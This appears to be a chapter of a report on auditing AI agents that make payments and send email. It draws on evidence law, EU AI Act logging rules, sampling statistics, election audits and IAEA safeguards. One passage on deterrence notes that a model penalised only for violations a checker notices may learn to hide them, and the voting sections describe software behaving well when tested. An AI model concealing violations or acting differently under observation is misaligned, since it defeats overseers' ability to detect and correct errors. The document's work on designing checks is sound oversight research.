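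In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) has proposed a federal Rule 707 for machine-generated evidence. A party offering a machine's output without an expert would have to meet the reliability test for expert testimony if the same output from a person would count as expert testimony. The proposal excludes simple scientific instruments. The committee reviewed it again in May 2026 (Furman, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026). Utah's legislature has already approved its own Rule 707, in force since 6 March (Utah State Courts, *Rules of Evidence*, 2026).

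The federal proposal would cover only some of an agent's output. An agent's conclusion that a signature on an invoice is forged resembles expert testimony, so the party offering it would have to show that the method was reliable. The party would not have to do this for a log entry recording that the agent paid $4,000, because a clerk could testify to the same fact without being an expert. Horizon's list of transactions might fall outside the rule for the same reason.

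### What the EU AI Act requires of logs

The rules above apply once a dispute reaches court. The EU's AI Act requires some operators to create and keep records before any dispute arises. Its logging duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness. They would probably not cover an agent that pays a firm's bills.

Four articles matter most:

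- **Article 12** requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system. The Act specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd.
- **Article 14** requires designs that let people oversee the system, override it and stop it. For most biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and Article 12 requires the log to identify them.
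- **Article 19** requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.
- **Article 26** places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. It must also monitor how the system works, and tell people when it uses certain high-risk systems to make or assist decisions about them.

These articles require recording, but not a complete record of every action. None of them requires anyone other than the provider to write the log, so a provider can comply by writing and storing it itself, although such a log cannot show that nothing is missing. The articles also do not give the person affected a right to see the log. Authorities can request the logs, and Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision. That explanation comes from the deployer, whose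 records may be in dispute.

Six months is also a short time to keep logs. A firm in England normally has six years to sue for breach of contract, and a sub-postmaster might have needed transaction records from a decade earlier. Other laws can require longer storage, and Articles 19 and 26 require a period appropriate to the system's purpose, but the log may still be gone if someone complains after seven months.

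An amendment in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Standards bodies are drafting the technical detail. ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging by AI systems, and the European draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the EU formally adopts a European standard for this purpose, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the duties it covers. A customer would then find it hard to challenge any gap in the standard's treatment of completeness under the Act.

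### Who should lose when the record is silent

Sometimes nobody can establish what happened, because a log is missing, two records conflict, or the only record comes from one of the parties. A court still has to decide the case, and the burden of proof determines who loses.

In a criminal case, the prosecution should have to prove that the software records it relies on are reliable. Criminal law already accepts that some guilty people will go free so that fewer innocent people go to prison, and presuming reliability when the prosecution hasn't proved it weakens that protection. Disputes about agents will more often be civil, between a customer and an operator over money. Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) notes that Parliament repealed the civil equivalent of section 69 in 1995 without replacing it with a presumption. Civil courts are therefore freer to decide how much weight to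 give a log.

The main argument for making the operator bear the uncertainty is that the operator has more control over the records. It chooses the software, decides what to log and can arrange for an outside party to keep a second record. A customer can do little of this after the event. If missing records count against the customer, the operator also saves money by keeping poor records.

Operators could reasonably reply that a customer might tell an agent to buy something, regret it, and deny having given the instruction. If the operator lost whenever its records didn't show what the customer had said, dishonest customers could exploit the gaps. The operator would also have reason to log everything its customers did, which would reduce their privacy and raise prices. And an operator can't prove that its software has no bugs, just as sub-postmasters couldn't prove that Horizon had one.

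Putting the burden of proof on the operator can work at high volume, as it does in UK payment law. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, if a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank must prove that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and unaffected by technical faults. A record that someone used the customer's card or password does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment. British banks can handle billions of payments a year under this rule because they have to prove this only when a customer disputes a payment, and few do. But larger businesses can agree to give up this protection, so the firm should check its contract with the bank.

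The rule helps less if the firm gave an agent valid credentials, because the bank can then prove that it authenticated the payment but has no record of what the firm told the agent to do.

Under an EU product liability directive that applies to products sold from December 2026, including software, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The directive covers injury and property damage but not purely financial loss, so it would not help a firm whose agent paid the wrong account. The same presumption would suit such cases, though, because it removes the advantage of withholding a record.

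The proposals from the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies would work similarly in British courts. The party relying on a computer would first disclose basic material such as its list of known faults, its records of changes to the system and its security audits. The challenger would not have to identify a bug beforehand. If that material were missing or revealed serious problems, the party would have to prove that those gaps or problems could not have affected the record. This first step should take a competent operator little work, since it already keeps such documents. The procedure would have made a great difference to sub-postmasters, although it still depends on honest disclosure.

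The firm and the payment agent's operator could agree in advance that each bears the risk of uncertainty about what it controls. The operator would bear it for tool calls, software faults and any record it agreed to keep. The firm would bear it for its own instructions and approvals, provided it had a copy of them that the operator couldn't alter. If the operator's log for an afternoon were missing and $12,000 had left the account, the operator would have to repay the money unless it could show from other evidence that the firm had ordered the payment.

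## Direct checks kept as a sample

Many disputes over an operator's records arise because nobody checked the action while it was still easy to check. A firm can avoid some of these disputes if it has a monitor review every action and directly checks a random sample of those the monitor passes.

The firm can also use the sample to estimate the share of bad payments among those the payment gateway passes, which it cannot work out from the gateway's miss rate alone. If a bookkeeper picks passed payments at random and checks them, the share of bad ones in her sample is a direct estimate.

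### How many checks are enough

Suppose a share p of the passed payments is bad. One random check has a probability of 1 − p of finding nothing wrong, so n checks all find nothing with a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. To reduce that probability to 5%, the bookkeeper needs:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If 1% of the payments are bad, she needs n = 299 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad payment. If she finds none, the firm can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the passed payments are bad. If she finds none in her usual 200 checks, it can say with the same confidence that fewer than about 1.5% are bad.

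However, 1% of 10,000 payments is still 100 bad ones. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 are bad, she would need about 30,000 clean checks, which is every payment for three months. She can combine samples from different months, so 299 clean checks a month for a year would bring the upper limit down to about 0.08%. Combining them is valid only if the agent, the gateway and the mix of payments stay much the same. If the operator switches to a new model in June, the earlier checks are weak evidence about later payments.

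The formula also assumes that she recognises every bad payment she checks. If she recognises 95% of them, p becomes 0.95p and she needs 314 checks. Auditors who re-run a sample of a model's computations make the same adjustment.

Sampling is a poor way to find rare violations. If three of the month's 10,000 payments are bad and she checks a share f of the 10,000, the probability that she misses all three is about (1 − f)³. To reduce this to 5%, she would have to check about 6,300 payments, or 63%. With 299 checks, she would have a 9% chance of finding any of the three.

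Financial auditors partly solve this problem by sampling dollars instead of payments. Suppose the month's payments total $5 million and the three bad ones are $10,000 each. The bad payments make up 0.03% of the payments but 0.6% of the money. If the bookkeeper picks dollars at random and checks the payment each belongs to, about 500 picks give her a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three.

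This works because a large bad payment does more harm than a small one. Emails have no similar measure of possible harm, since one message containing a patient's diagnosis can do more harm than a thousand others. The firm could still check a larger share of the emails that go to outside addresses or carry attachments. It should also keep part of the sample random, because the worst mistakes may be in messages that nobody thought were risky.

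### Audits as a deterrent

A sample that would probably miss three violations can still make each of them unprofitable. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) made this reasoning standard in economics. If q is the chance of a check, F is the penalty and g is the gain from a violation, compliance pays when:

q × F ≥ g

Suppose the operator has promised to match every invoice to a delivery note and saves $10 each time it skips a match. If the penalty for a skipped match is $200, the firm needs to check 5% of payments. At that rate, the firm has only a 14% chance of catching an operator that skips three matches, but the operator gains nothing on average by skipping them. If the checks detect only half of the violations, the firm needs to check 10% of payments.

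The firm could check less often and set a higher penalty. With a penalty of $20,000, a checking rate of 0.05% would be enough in theory. But a small operator may be unable to pay a large penalty, and a court may refuse to enforce one that is out of proportion to the harm. An operator close to bankruptcy also has little to lose from a larger penalty.

The formula fits an operator who deliberately skips checks better than it fits an AI agent, because the operator, not the agent, pays the penalty. Most of an agent's bad payments are also mistakes that benefit nobody at the operator, so the operator's choice is how much to spend on preventing them.

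For example, a better monitor might cost the operator $2,000 a month and prevent 30 bad payments a month. With a 5% audit rate and a $200 penalty per bad payment found, it would save the operator only $300 a month in expected penalties (30 × 0.05 × $200), so the operator has no financial reason to buy it. The penalty would have to be at least $1,334 for the savings to cover the monitor's cost. The firm should therefore base the penalty on what prevention costs.

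An operator can try to pass the incentive on to the agent by penalising violations during training. But if a model loses reward only for violations a checker notices, it may learn to hide its violations. Penalties on the operator also don't deter outsiders. The fraudster who posed as the paper merchant has no contract with the firm and loses nothing if the operator pays a fine.

In either case, the firm should choose which payments to check only after the agent has made them, so that the operator can't predict the sample. The penalty also has to be based on what the check finds, as it was for the auditors in Gujarat whose pay depended on repeat measurements.

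### Software independence in elections

Elections have used computers and direct checks together for decades. In the 2000s, many American voters used touch-screen machines that kept only an electronic record of each vote. If someone questioned the result, officials had nothing to compare it with. In response, Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, proposed requiring voting systems to be software-independent, meaning that an undetected error in the software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome.

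Rivest's maxim is "Verify the election results, not the voting system". In *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, Rivest (2008) suggests testing a system by imagining an adversary who can secretly replace any of its software. If the adversary could then change the outcome without fear of detection, the system is software-dependent. The adversary also stands for ordinary bugs, since it is effectively impossible to show that complex voting software has none.

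Hand-marked paper ballots counted by a scanner pass this test. The scanner may be wrong, but people can count the same ballots without it. Rivest calls such a system strongly software-independent, because officials can also correct the outcome without holding the election again. With a weakly software-independent system, officials can detect an error but cannot recover the true result.

He considers three alternatives insufficient:

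- Officials can test some machines during the election, but malicious software might behave well whenever it detects a test.
- They can confirm that a machine is running the certified software, much as hardware attestation does, but the certified software may contain errors.
- They can have several companies' systems record the same votes, but each system would still depend on its own software.

Rivest also gives an example of a completeness problem. Some polling places use electronic poll books to record who has voted. If a poll book keeps no paper record, nobody can check whether the number of ballots matches the number of voters without trusting its software. Extra ballots could therefore go unnoticed even if every ballot is on paper.

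### How a risk-limiting audit works

A risk-limiting audit carries out the check that software independence makes possible. Officials read randomly chosen ballots by eye until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they don't find that evidence, they count every ballot by hand.

Mark Lindeman, Philip Stark and Vincent Yates published a simple version called BRAVO in 2012. Suppose the scanners report that one candidate won 55% of a million votes and her only opponent won 45%. With a risk limit of 5%, the audit works like this:

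1. Officials publish the result and a list of how many ballots each box holds. They then draw ballots at random.
2. A score starts at 1. For each ballot drawn, they multiply it by 1.1 if the vote is for the reported winner and by 0.9 if it is for the loser. These numbers are twice the reported shares.
3. They stop and confirm the result if the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by 5%.
4. Otherwise they keep drawing, and can move to a full hand count at any time. The hand count replaces the scanners' result.

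If the candidates had tied, each ballot would be equally likely to raise the score by 10% or lower it by 10%, so on average the score would not change. Similarly, a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the reported winner had actually lost, the bets would be worse than fair, so an audit confirms a wrong outcome at most 5% of the time.

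If the reported shares are correct, the score tends to rise, and officials need to read about 600 of the million ballots on average. The bookkeeper needed 6,300 checks to find three bad payments in 10,000, but the audit needs far fewer because it tests a much weaker claim. The scanners would have had to switch at least 50,000 votes to turn a tie into a 10-point win, and errors that common are easy to find. If the reported margin were one point, the audit would need about 60,000 ballots on average.

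The firm can save work in the same way by choosing a claim that matches what it needs to know. A claim that bad payments cost less than $50,000 a month takes far fewer checks to support than a claim that there were none.

### Voters who don't check their ballots

A risk-limiting audit relies on paper ballots, which provide no assurance unless they accurately record what voters chose (Appel, DeMillo and Stark, 2020, *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters*). Many American voters now use a ballot-marking device, a touch-screen computer that prints their choices on paper. If a hacked device prints the wrong name, an audit will count the wrong vote. Only the voter can catch this, by reading the printout before putting it in the scanner.

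Rivest's definition assumes that enough voters will do so. *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, 2020) reports the first experiment to measure this under realistic conditions. The researchers set up mock polling places in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and told 241 participants that they were trying out a new type of voting machine. The ballot had 13 races from the city's most recent midterm election, and the researchers changed one race on each printout.

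Among the 91 participants who received no special prompting, 40% looked at the printout for at least two seconds, and only 6.6% told a poll worker about the error. The researchers then tried several ways to improve this:

| What the researchers added | Participants | Reported the error to a poll worker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91 | 6.6% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 6.7% |
| A reminder before voting | 30 | 6.7% |
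| A reminder at the scanner that the paper is the official record | 25 | 16% |
| A question at the scanner about whether they had carefully reviewed each selection | 31 | 12.9% |
| The same question, plus a written list of candidates to vote for | 21 | 85.7% |

The groups were small, so the percentages are uncertain, but the last result is too large to be due to chance. The list gave voters something to compare the printout with. Without it, they had to rely on memory, and some doubted themselves. Of the 44 people who wrote in the exit survey that something on the ballot was wrong, five thought the mistake might have been their own.

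Other research suggests that voters can find errors but usually don't look. *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore, 2020) reached that conclusion from an experiment. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum and colleagues, 2022), participants who were required to compare their ballots with a list made only 4 errors in 1,440 contests. Real voters seem to be about as careless as those in Ann Arbor. *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* (Appel) cites a study of a real polling place where half of the voters did not inspect their printouts and the others spent an average of 3.9 seconds on a ballot with 18 contests.

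A few alert voters might be enough to expose an attack if officials noticed a pattern in their complaints. Bernhard and colleagues consider a race with a 1% margin and 1,000 voters at each polling place. To change the outcome, an attacker has to switch about five votes per polling place without the voters correcting them. If voters correct 80% of misprinted ballots, each polling place gets about 20 complaints. If they correct 20%, it gets 1.25. At the experiment's 6.6% rate, there would be roughly one complaint for every three polling places, and officials would probably blame the voter.

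Wallach (2019), in *On the security of ballot marking devices*, is more optimistic and argues that officials can gain confidence in the devices by auditing them. Auditors, at least, have been told to look for errors. But audits have the same weakness as other tests of voting machines, because malicious software may be able to distinguish auditors from voters. Bernhard and colleagues consider it safest for voters to mark ballots by hand until someone shows that voters can reliably verify printed ones in real elections.

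Asking staff to "please review" an agent's work resembles the sign above the scanner. The bookkeeper's sample is more like the written list, because she has an invoice to compare with each payment and checking is her job. When a person must approve an agent's email, the firm could ask them to enter the intended recipient before they see the draft.

### Seals, cameras and nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors also combine monitoring with direct checks, but they make the direct check first. An inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) might weigh a cylinder of uranium and test its contents, then attach a seal that nobody can open without leaving a mark. A camera may also record the storage room. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the footage has no gaps, the earlier measurement still holds.

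The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. If somebody breaks the seal, inspectors have to measure the uranium again, because the seal doesn't measure anything. Financial Express' *Where is Iran’s enriched uranium?* explains that inspectors lose continuity of knowledge when monitoring is interrupted for so long that they can't verify the material's movement, storage or condition.

Under a 2015 agreement, the IAEA monitored Iran's uranium and its production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In February 2021, Iran stopped implementing its commitments under the agreement. Crisis Group quotes the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, warning that confidence in continuity of knowledge was declining because inspectors could not reach their monitoring equipment.

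In June 2022, Iran removed all the equipment that the IAEA had installed under the agreement. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), inspectors lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges as a result, and they will not be able to restore it. Inspectors could count every centrifuge they were shown, but they could not work out from that count how many others Iran had made and stored elsewhere.

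The uranium was different, because inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants and measure it. They did so until June 2025, when Israel and then the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. At that point, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

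That figure has become less useful over time. The IAEA aims to detect within one month whether anyone has diverted enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), published less than three months after the attacks, reported that verification was already overdue.

Satellite images are a poor substitute. In February 2026, the IAEA told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium, but the images could not show what the vehicles were carrying. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again later that month. By June, the IAEA could provide no information about the stockpile's current size, composition or location.

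A report of 13 November concluded that the IAEA still could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful use. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. At a meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy (2026) in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

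Iran argues that it doesn't have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Whether or not Iran is right, the dispute shows that a direct check may depend on the cooperation of the party under inspection. A firm should therefore make sure its contract gives it access to the operator's records during a dispute, when the operator has the most reason to refuse.

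If inspectors return, they can weigh and test whatever uranium they find. If they find all 440.9 kilograms, they will have good evidence that Iran did not divert any of that stock. If they find only 300, they will have to work out whether the attacks destroyed or buried the rest, or Iran moved it.

### Which of an agent's actions can someone still examine?

The scanner's count and the inspector's seal both extend a direct check that remains possible. People can recount the ballots and measure the uranium again because the paper and the metal still exist. An AI agent's actions vary much more in what they leave behind:

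| Action | What remains | What a later check can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Changing code in a system that keeps old versions | Both versions | What changed, and whether the new code works |
| Paying an invoice | The bank's entry, the invoice and usually the goods | Whether the firm owed the money and the right account received it |
| Sending an email | The recipient's copy | What it said, if the recipient cooperates |
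| Deleting a file | A backup, if someone made one | What the file contained at the time of the backup |
| Reading or copying a confidential file | The same file, unchanged | Nothing about whether the agent read it |

The firm can accept an imperfect monitor for the first two actions, because a sample of direct checks will show how often it fails. For the last one, the access log is the only evidence, and examining the file won't fill a gap in it. The firm should therefore keep files that the agent doesn't need out of its reach, instead of relying on a monitor to report that the agent never opened them.

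Computations have a similar problem. Harack and colleagues propose using chips to check AI agreements, partly because chips are physical objects and so are easier to verifiably control than data or algorithms. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre years later, but can't find out what they computed unless someone kept a record.

An operator can make more actions checkable by changing how the agent carries them out. A delete command can move files to a folder that the agent can't empty and keep them there for 30 days. A mail gateway can keep a copy of each outgoing message, though this reduces privacy. The operator has to set this up before the agent acts, just as election officials have to choose paper ballots before anyone votes.

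The firm can also use the inspectors' method for records that change often. Suppose the bookkeeper compares all 4,000 suppliers' bank details with the original documents on 1 March and keeps a copy of the verified list. A monitor outside the agent's control then logs every change. If the log has no gaps by 31 March, she needs to check only the suppliers whose details have changed. If the monitor was off for an hour, she has to compare the whole list with her copy and investigate any change that the log doesn't explain. She will then know whether the list is correct now, but not whether the agent sent it to someone during that hour.
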